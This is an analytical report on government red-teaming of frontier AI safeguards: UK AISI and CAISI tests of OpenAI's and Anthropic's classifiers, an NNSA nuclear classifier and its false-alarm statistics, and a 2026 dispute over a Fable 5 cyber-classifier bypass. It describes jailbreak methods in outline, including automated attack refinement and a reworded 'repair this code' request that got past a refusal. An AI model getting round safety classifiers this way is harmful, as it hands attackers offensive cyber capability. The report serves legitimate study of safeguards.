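UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. In some cases it trained its classifiers further. It also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the improvement. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. UK AISI found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check, which tests of the model alone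 might have missed.

OpenAI writes that, towards the end of the testing, a tester needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many warnings in the process. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would therefore probably have lost the account before finishing. This is an inference, because the testers worked with bans switched off, and it depends on somebody acting on the warnings in time. OpenAI does not claim that its filters were impossible to beat. It also reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

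Some of the dozen or so reports describe failures that UK AISI found with privileged access and that an outsider would have had much more trouble finding. These reports are useful for repairs but are weak evidence of how exposed the product was. A company that opens its systems to testers will probably receive more reports than one that offers only a chat window, so counting reports alone would make the more open company look less safe.

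### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its account on September 12, 2025, the same day as OpenAI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers Anthropic uses against jailbreaks. Both institutes tried several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and testing continued afterwards.

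The testers could choose among versions of a model that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected one and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Anthropic told them how it had built its safeguards, which weaknesses it already knew about and which requests it prohibited. It also let them see the classifier's scores as they worked, which showed how close a failed request had come to getting through, while an ordinary user would learn only that it had failed. During the most intense periods the teams were in touch daily.

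Government testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of them directly. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic's engineers concluded that the fault lay in the design of the safeguards, so they restructured the system instead of just blocking that technique.

The testers had also built software that automatically improved attacks, and had recently used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so the fix was apparently unfinished when the company published its account. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the testers found, how long repairs took, or how often attacks succeeded before and after the changes.

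The institutes did not fill these gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* briefly confirms that the institute had in-depth access to both companies' models, including tools and safeguard details that are not public, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. On September 25, CAISI did much the same in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and took credit for "concrete security improvements".

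Officials have confirmed that the work took place, and CAISI endorses the general claim that it led to improvements. Only the companies have described how fast they made the repairs or how strong the safeguards were by the end. I would not assume that the companies exaggerated, since the testers could have contradicted them, but the testers also had a reason to stay on good terms with them. Irving had told TIME that January, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He thought this was hard to avoid when everything was voluntary.

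That also explains why these sessions look much smoother than the June 2026 dispute. Testers who thought a fix was inadequate could say so and try to break it again, but the company decided when to release the product. Any serious disagreement about that decision would have stayed private.

### Secret knowledge and private conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic could show UK AISI a great deal because they owned the material. Joint work is harder when it involves state secrets held by the government or customer conversations held by the developer.

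In 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody settled what the phrase meant. Officials asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it. The companies refused because they feared that other governments would demand the same and because they had spent millions protecting their models from theft. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

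UK AISI would be testing models on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers worried that a company could use what it saw to make a model hide unsafe behaviour and pass the tests. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

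They used harmless substitutes instead. Irving gave the example of asking about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give detailed experimental advice about it could do the same for a dangerous one. This is sensible when the danger lies in a general skill, such as designing an experiment, but works less well for a particular dangerous fact, which may have no harmless equivalent. A promise to keep no logs suits a test of capability, where the developer should not learn the questions, but an engineer repairing a safeguard needs to see exactly what got past it.

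Nuclear weapons are a difficult case because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and a developer that wants to block dangerous questions has to know what they look like. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had since built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, with help from the department's national laboratories.

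NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs meant to distinguish talk about developing a weapon from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

Anthropic and NNSA then had to test whether the classifier worked. NNSA's experts could not read and label real conversations because Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic could not do the labeling alone because NNSA could not release the classified knowledge it required. Instead, Anthropic used examples supplied by NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and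 they repeated the process.

In 1980, the NSA had asked cryptographers to accept a danger that it could not show them. NNSA did better because it shared its knowledge in a form that engineers could use without learning the secrets behind it. Anthropic still had to trust that NNSA's list of warning signs was complete. If NNSA left out a sign because it was too secret to share, the classifier might miss it, and so might any test that Anthropic built from NNSA's examples.

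### What the nuclear figures mean

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. NNSA checked the scores against the labels.

Anthropic does not give the exact number of prompts, but the three percentages together reveal the mixture. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

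0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

which makes h about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test consisted of harmful prompts. That is a reasonable way to measure detection, but it leaves rather few harmless prompts on which to measure false alarms.

Suppose there were 100 harmless prompts, which would bring the total to about 370 and fit Anthropic's "hundreds". A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Zero false alarms in a test of that size therefore shows that the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, but not necessarily zero.

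Three per cent may sound low, but it would be hopeless for a monitoring system. Take a million conversations on nuclear subjects and imagine that 100 of them, one in 10,000, are harmful. (Anthropic has not published the real proportion, so this number is only for illustration.) With 94.8 per cent detection, the classifier catches about 95 of the 100. The number of innocent conversations it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

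| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Harmful share of all flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 95 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Even when the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000, more than nine in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. In general, if p is the proportion of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the harmful share of flags is

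pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, the flags are mostly right only if f is about as small. Better detection hardly helps, because a classifier that caught every harmful conversation would find only five more in the million and still flag the same innocent ones.

Establishing a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would take a far larger test. Testers would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher. Anthropic could generate that many, but they would have to resemble what people really write, and the best source of such examples is private user traffic, which NNSA could not see.

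#### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental part of its safeguards. It soon produced false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, flagging some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic had taken the synthetic test as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical and research discussions. But the test prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while real users often wrote something in between.

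A second tool corrected these mistakes by summarising several flagged conversations and reviewing them together, which gave it enough context to recognise that people were discussing the news. In the example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, suppose that a second check clears 95 per cent of the innocent conversations and keeps 95 per cent of the harmful ones. About 50 innocent and 90 harmful conversations remain, so nearly two-thirds of the flags are now right. However, the second check has to use something the first one lacked, because it adds little if both tools misread the same conversations for the same reason.

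The effect of a false alarm also depends on what follows the flag. If someone reviews the conversation and dismisses the flag, the user may never notice, though a stranger may have read what they wrote. If the system blocks the answer or closes the account, the false alarm harms the user directly. An error rate that is tolerable for monitoring can therefore be far too high for automatic blocking.

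Anthropic cites an accidental test as evidence that the classifier caught real attempts. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is better than a test in which everyone knows what to expect. But the red-teamers were Anthropic employees doing their usual work, and the company does not say how many prompts they sent.

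Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real conversations, but it published no detection or false-alarm rate for them. The false-alarm rate would be fairly easy to estimate by reviewing a sample of flags and counting the conversations checked. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for the few harmful ones the classifier missed. NNSA's experts are best qualified to recognise them, but Anthropic was protecting its users' data from those experts.

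### The agreements in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's policy. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies could take part or comment through a working group that CAISI convened. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that every major American frontier developer had agreed to voluntary testing before release. In June, an executive order added plans for a separate voluntary review.

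CAISI was in a weaker position than this suggests. Congress had not given it a permanent legal basis, and earlier that year its new director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days. Burns had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country to take the post. The *Washington Post* reported that White House officials were worried about his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. This objection is hard for a testing body to satisfy, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned how at the companies that build them. UK AISI had also recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

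CAISI also worked with companies on the tests themselves. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI under a 2025 research agreement. The questions are realistic but ambiguous, because a chemist might use the same procedure to make something useful or something dangerous. The artificial nuclear prompts had mostly left out such cases. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale is keeping the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on it, which would make the scores meaningless.

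The British side of the arrangement had become less certain by September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

By November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In 2024 anyone could read how many hacking challenges CAISI had set Claude and how many the model had solved. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely on the companies even for these figures.

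## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department became the first American agency to use its legal powers to limit the release of a frontier model. It acted three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Government researchers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, much as they had with earlier models in 2025. This time, the government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about the significance of a flaw.

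### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic had given a small group of security teams and software companies an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing programme. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software faults, and Anthropic said it would not offer that level of ability to everyone until it had stronger safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, said the safeguards were ready.

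Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, went on general sale with classifiers that screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. They also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards.

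Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's cyber classifiers would therefore have had a tool that Anthropic trusted only vetted defenders to use. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the classifiers. One outside firm sent Fable 5 single requests for help with attacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

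Anthropic disclosed at the launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Three days later, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. This was consistent with the launch announcement but left out UK AISI's progress.

### From Amazon's report to the order

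Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found what they considered a jailbreak. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to read the researchers' report. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found in it that Fable 5 had refused to look for security faults in some code but repaired the same code when the researchers worded the request differently. A model has to find a fault before it can repair it, so an attacker might use the repairs to locate the faults. The researchers still had to do some of the work by hand.

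Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Nolan (2026, *The week that changed AI*). Amazon, which partly owns Anthropic, had an obvious interest in not appearing to have singled it out.

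On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to them in three calls. He argued that the bypass did not open up the model as a real jailbreak would, according to a Politico report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had. The *Washington Post* reported a 90-minute deadline, while a White House official said the government had begged the company "for hours", according to a column reproduced in techyes' *Trump anthropic feud mythos fable white house* (2026). Both could be true if the deadline came after hours of calls. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that officials saw Fable 5 as a threat.

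Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night. The first official explanation was confusing. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA. But Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5, and there was little to jailbreak in Mythos 5 because Anthropic had deliberately removed its cyber safeguards.

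### How the order worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that a foreign military could also use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. BIS usually works from a public list of controlled items, but it can also tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

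Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he relied on. A regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The 2018 act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power, according to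 The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

#### Why everyone lost access

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Stanford's cryptographers had faced a similar difficulty in 1977 over foreign nationals in a lecture audience. For Anthropic, the foreign nationals included some of its own engineers and an unknown share of its customers' staff.

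Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address does not reveal citizenship. With criminal penalties threatened for violations, a complete shutdown was the only sure way to comply.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the ban on foreign employees might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

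#### Whether remote access is an export

Fable 5 users send text to the model over the internet and receive text back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Export rules developed around goods and information that cross borders, and Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that they fit cloud services badly.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June 2026, BIS had likewise said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to a technology was not a "release" of it. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

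Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond. It could argue that access amounts to a slow release, because a competitor who collects enough of the model's answers can obtain part of the model through distillation. Anthropic had itself complained that Chinese laboratories were doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from them.

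Rozenshtein suggests another argument, based on the regulations' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such a tool might count as technology, and the user would plainly have received it. This argument could justify controlling dangerous answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless uses.

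Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order.

The law also did not match the danger. Sen. Wyden's office has explained that "military-intelligence" users are only a narrow subset of foreign military and security bodies. The original 2018 power did not cover China's civilian Ministry of State Security. Yet if rewording a request really got around Fable 5's safeguards, criminals and civilian spies could do it as easily as a military agency. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Lutnick some factual basis for fearing diversion, but knew of no precedent for extending that ground to every foreigner in the world.

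### The government's case

Officials could cite Anthropic's own statements. The company had said that models of this class posed significant risks, and had advertised Mythos 5 as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. In 2023 Amodei had warned that a jailbreak could become a matter of "life or death", according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards held, and within three days a business partner reported getting past one of them.

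David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest on-the-record account. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon usable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused. He said Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

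If nobody could tell on Friday afternoon how far the bypass reached, officials had a reasonable argument for stopping access first and investigating afterwards, because Anthropic could switch a model back on but could not undo an attack. The argument would have been stronger if the government had explained what it needed to find out and how long that would take.

Another official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reported that yet another said the company had released the model knowing that a jailbreak was possible, and that officials complained it had failed to "honor" the president's new cyber order. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that was to review models under that order.

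These charges are weaker. The order was a week old at the launch, it made review voluntary, and the clearinghouse did not yet exist. Every developer also knows that its models can be jailbroken. OpenAI has warned that prompt injection, a related form of attack, may never be fully solved.

Anthropic said it had received explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5. However, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both claims could be true if the request came after the launch, or if different officials had dealt with the company. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that the American and British governments both reviewed the model beforehand, but this does not show that either approved its release.

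#### Motives reported by unnamed sources

Some of the reported reasons for the order are thinly sourced. One unnamed person told Semafor that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). That would explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, since Amazon's finding was about Fable 5's safeguards. But he may have covered both because they share the same underlying model.

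Another unnamed source suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Kahn repeats the claim without confirming it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, citing the Pentagon's own break with Anthropic, but his reaction does not show why Lutnick acted.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The timing makes his account hard to interpret. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. CAISI could have reproduced a single finding in that time, but it would have struggled to measure how far the bypass extended. If Kessler meant tests from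 before the launch, it is unclear why their results justified an order on June 12 but not on June 9.

### Anthropic's case and the open letter

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company examined a report it believed was behind the order and found a few minor software faults, all already known. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same faults without any bypass.

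Anthropic also defended its general approach. The company assumes that people will find narrow jailbreaks. It tries to make broad ones hard to develop, watches for misuse, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to trace attacks. By this reasoning, the system was built to handle findings like Amazon's. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

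The company did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Anthropic was judging its own product in its comparison with GPT-5.5, and the test was also narrow. Amazon's researchers had used code with simple faults that were already known. A weaker model's success on that code shows that this particular result added little, but not what Fable 5 would have done with the same wording on harder code.

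Many security experts nevertheless took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". More than 80 people signed it on June 14, and nearly 150 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included staff of Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos.

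The signatories wrote that Anthropic's new models were good at finding and exploiting software faults but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could review code similarly. They added that Fable 5's protections had been so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day. They feared the order would take the best tools from defenders while Chinese models caught up. Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

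If the signatories were right about Kimi, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese military intelligence. But officials were worried about more than routine code review. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which UK AISI tests hacking, and it could link several faults into one attack without help. A model that is ordinary at code review can still be exceptional at carrying out attacks. The signatories also had a stake, since many of them did the defensive work that the order disrupted.

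### The disagreements under the four questions

Nobody disputed that Fable 5 had repaired the code, but there was disagreement over whether this counted as getting past a safeguard. Moussouris said it did not, because defenders need a model to repair faults. Yet the model had refused the plainer request, so the new wording had got something past the filter. The testers still needed to know whether Anthropic had meant to block the plainer request or had caught it only in its safety margin.

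Officials and Anthropic made different comparisons when judging how much Fable 5 adds to what attackers already have. An official said that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The official was talking about the whole underlying model, while Anthropic was talking about the few faults in Amazon's report. To connect the two, researchers could use the same wording on harder code with unpublished faults, then compare Fable 5's results with those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5. Results close to GPT-5.5's would support Anthropic, and results close to Mythos 5's would support the government.

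Officials had demanded a fix, but on June 12 there was none to test. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Engineers could test part of her claim by building a stricter classifier and counting how many ordinary repair requests it blocked, but they could not determine from that count how many blocked repairs were worth accepting to stop one attacker.

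**Is the remaining risk acceptable, and who decides?** Anthropic was willing to tolerate narrow jailbreaks as long as it could detect misuse. The official who spoke to Axios said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own security systems were strong enough. Repairing Fable 5 could not meet that condition, which depended on the government's defences. A person familiar with the matter called the arrangement a "de-facto licensing regime".

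Kessler later told Congress that such a letter did not require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who in the administration would decide. By then Anthropic's engineers had been meeting officials for several days to work on a specific flaw, with no published standard for when the work would be good enough.

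## The technical meetings and the lifting of the controls

Anthropic's staff began meeting government officials online soon after the order of June 12, 2026, and within three days some of the company's most senior technical people were in Washington. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order. By then Anthropic had built a new safety classifier, CAISI had tested it, and the company had made several promises about future models. What the two sides did is much easier to establish than which of their actions changed the government's mind.

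### From the order to the return of Fable 5

Dario Amodei spent the weekend of June 13 and 14 on the phone, trying to persuade the administration to reverse its decision, according to press accounts that Nolan summarises. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that company representatives also held "numerous virtual meetings" with officials about specific security issues. Lutnick joined some of the weekend conversations. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved".

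The best-documented session took place at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report, names three of the people Anthropic sent: Nicholas Carlini, one of its leading security researchers; Logan Graham, who runs the team that evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. The Commerce Department and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the talks, though Lutnick did not attend that day. CAISI, whose staff had evaluated Fable 5 before its release, also took part.

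The engineers could not have settled everything on the agenda, because some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better. The Decoder reported plans for further meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

The talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday, and Nolan calls the result an impasse. President Trump sounded more optimistic on Wednesday at the G7 summit in France, which Amodei also attended. Quartz (2026) reported that he said of the talks, "Going fine, I think it's going fine," and that Lutnick agreed. On Thursday, June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a joint method of judging future jailbreaks. GMT8 Press (2026), citing unnamed sources, added that Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick a proposal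 promising closer cooperation and faster repairs. This report is weak evidence by itself, but the proposal it describes resembles what Anthropic announced twelve days later.

Much less is public about the following week. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company and the government were in regular contact throughout. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people who said that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction. At some point in this period, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards.

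#### Mythos 5 returns to selected users

On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the original order had barred from using the model, could use it too. Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had led to "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

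He released Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials were separately worried about the growing number of organisations that could use Mythos. Several weeks before the order, the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model. The *Washington Post* reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Other reports identified the Korean firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

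According to the *Post*, the expanded list damaged trust, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. An annex that Lutnick could change at will addressed this problem directly, without requiring a better classifier first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the approved group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month.

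#### The last approvals

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by June 27 other agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. Talks continued over the weekend. On Tuesday, June 30, Lutnick announced that the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and that nobody needed a licence to export either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1.

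Lutnick also lifted the controls on Mythos 5, but not all its former users regained access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access for its other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who received the model after lifting the legal restriction.

### What the other models could do

Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. In the report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match these results.

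Anthropic reports that many models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It names eight: those three, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, inexpensive model.

This is good evidence that an attacker did not need Fable 5 to get what Amazon's researchers got. Anthropic also concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos class, but supporting that conclusion would require a test on harder code, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe one.

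The administration's supporters made a much larger claim. In mid-June Lawrence reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If the technique in Amazon's report did this, Anthropic's conclusion was wrong. The government has published no test results that support the claim.

The NSA was among the most doubtful of the agencies involved. It pushed for controls before the launch, rejected the first repair, and was one of the last two agencies to approve Fable 5's return. Its rejection of the repair implies that its staff still thought someone could get around the safeguards, but the agency has not explained how they tested the safeguards or what the model produced when they got past them.

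Officials reportedly insisted at first on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Under that standard, any bypass counted as a failure, however minor, so Anthropic could not meet the demand even by showing that the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost nothing. Many security experts told reporters that no developer could meet it.

The argument that other models can do the same may also fail to reassure an official. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He thought this was a reason to strengthen computer systems instead of policing individual models, but an official could equally conclude that the weaker models were already too dangerous.

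#### Whether the bypass reached anything harmful

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. It puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in its mildest category, in which a user gets the model to answer requests that are probably harmless.

Anthropic's explanation of its classifiers makes this a little less clear. The company distinguishes the probably harmless requests in its safety margin from ambiguous ones, which plainly concern cybersecurity and could help either an attacker or a defender. It gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, and Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic's account is consistent, because it allows that a minor jailbreak can sometimes reach ambiguous behaviour, but officials had some reason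 to think that the technique had gone beyond the safety margin.

### The new classifier and its block rate

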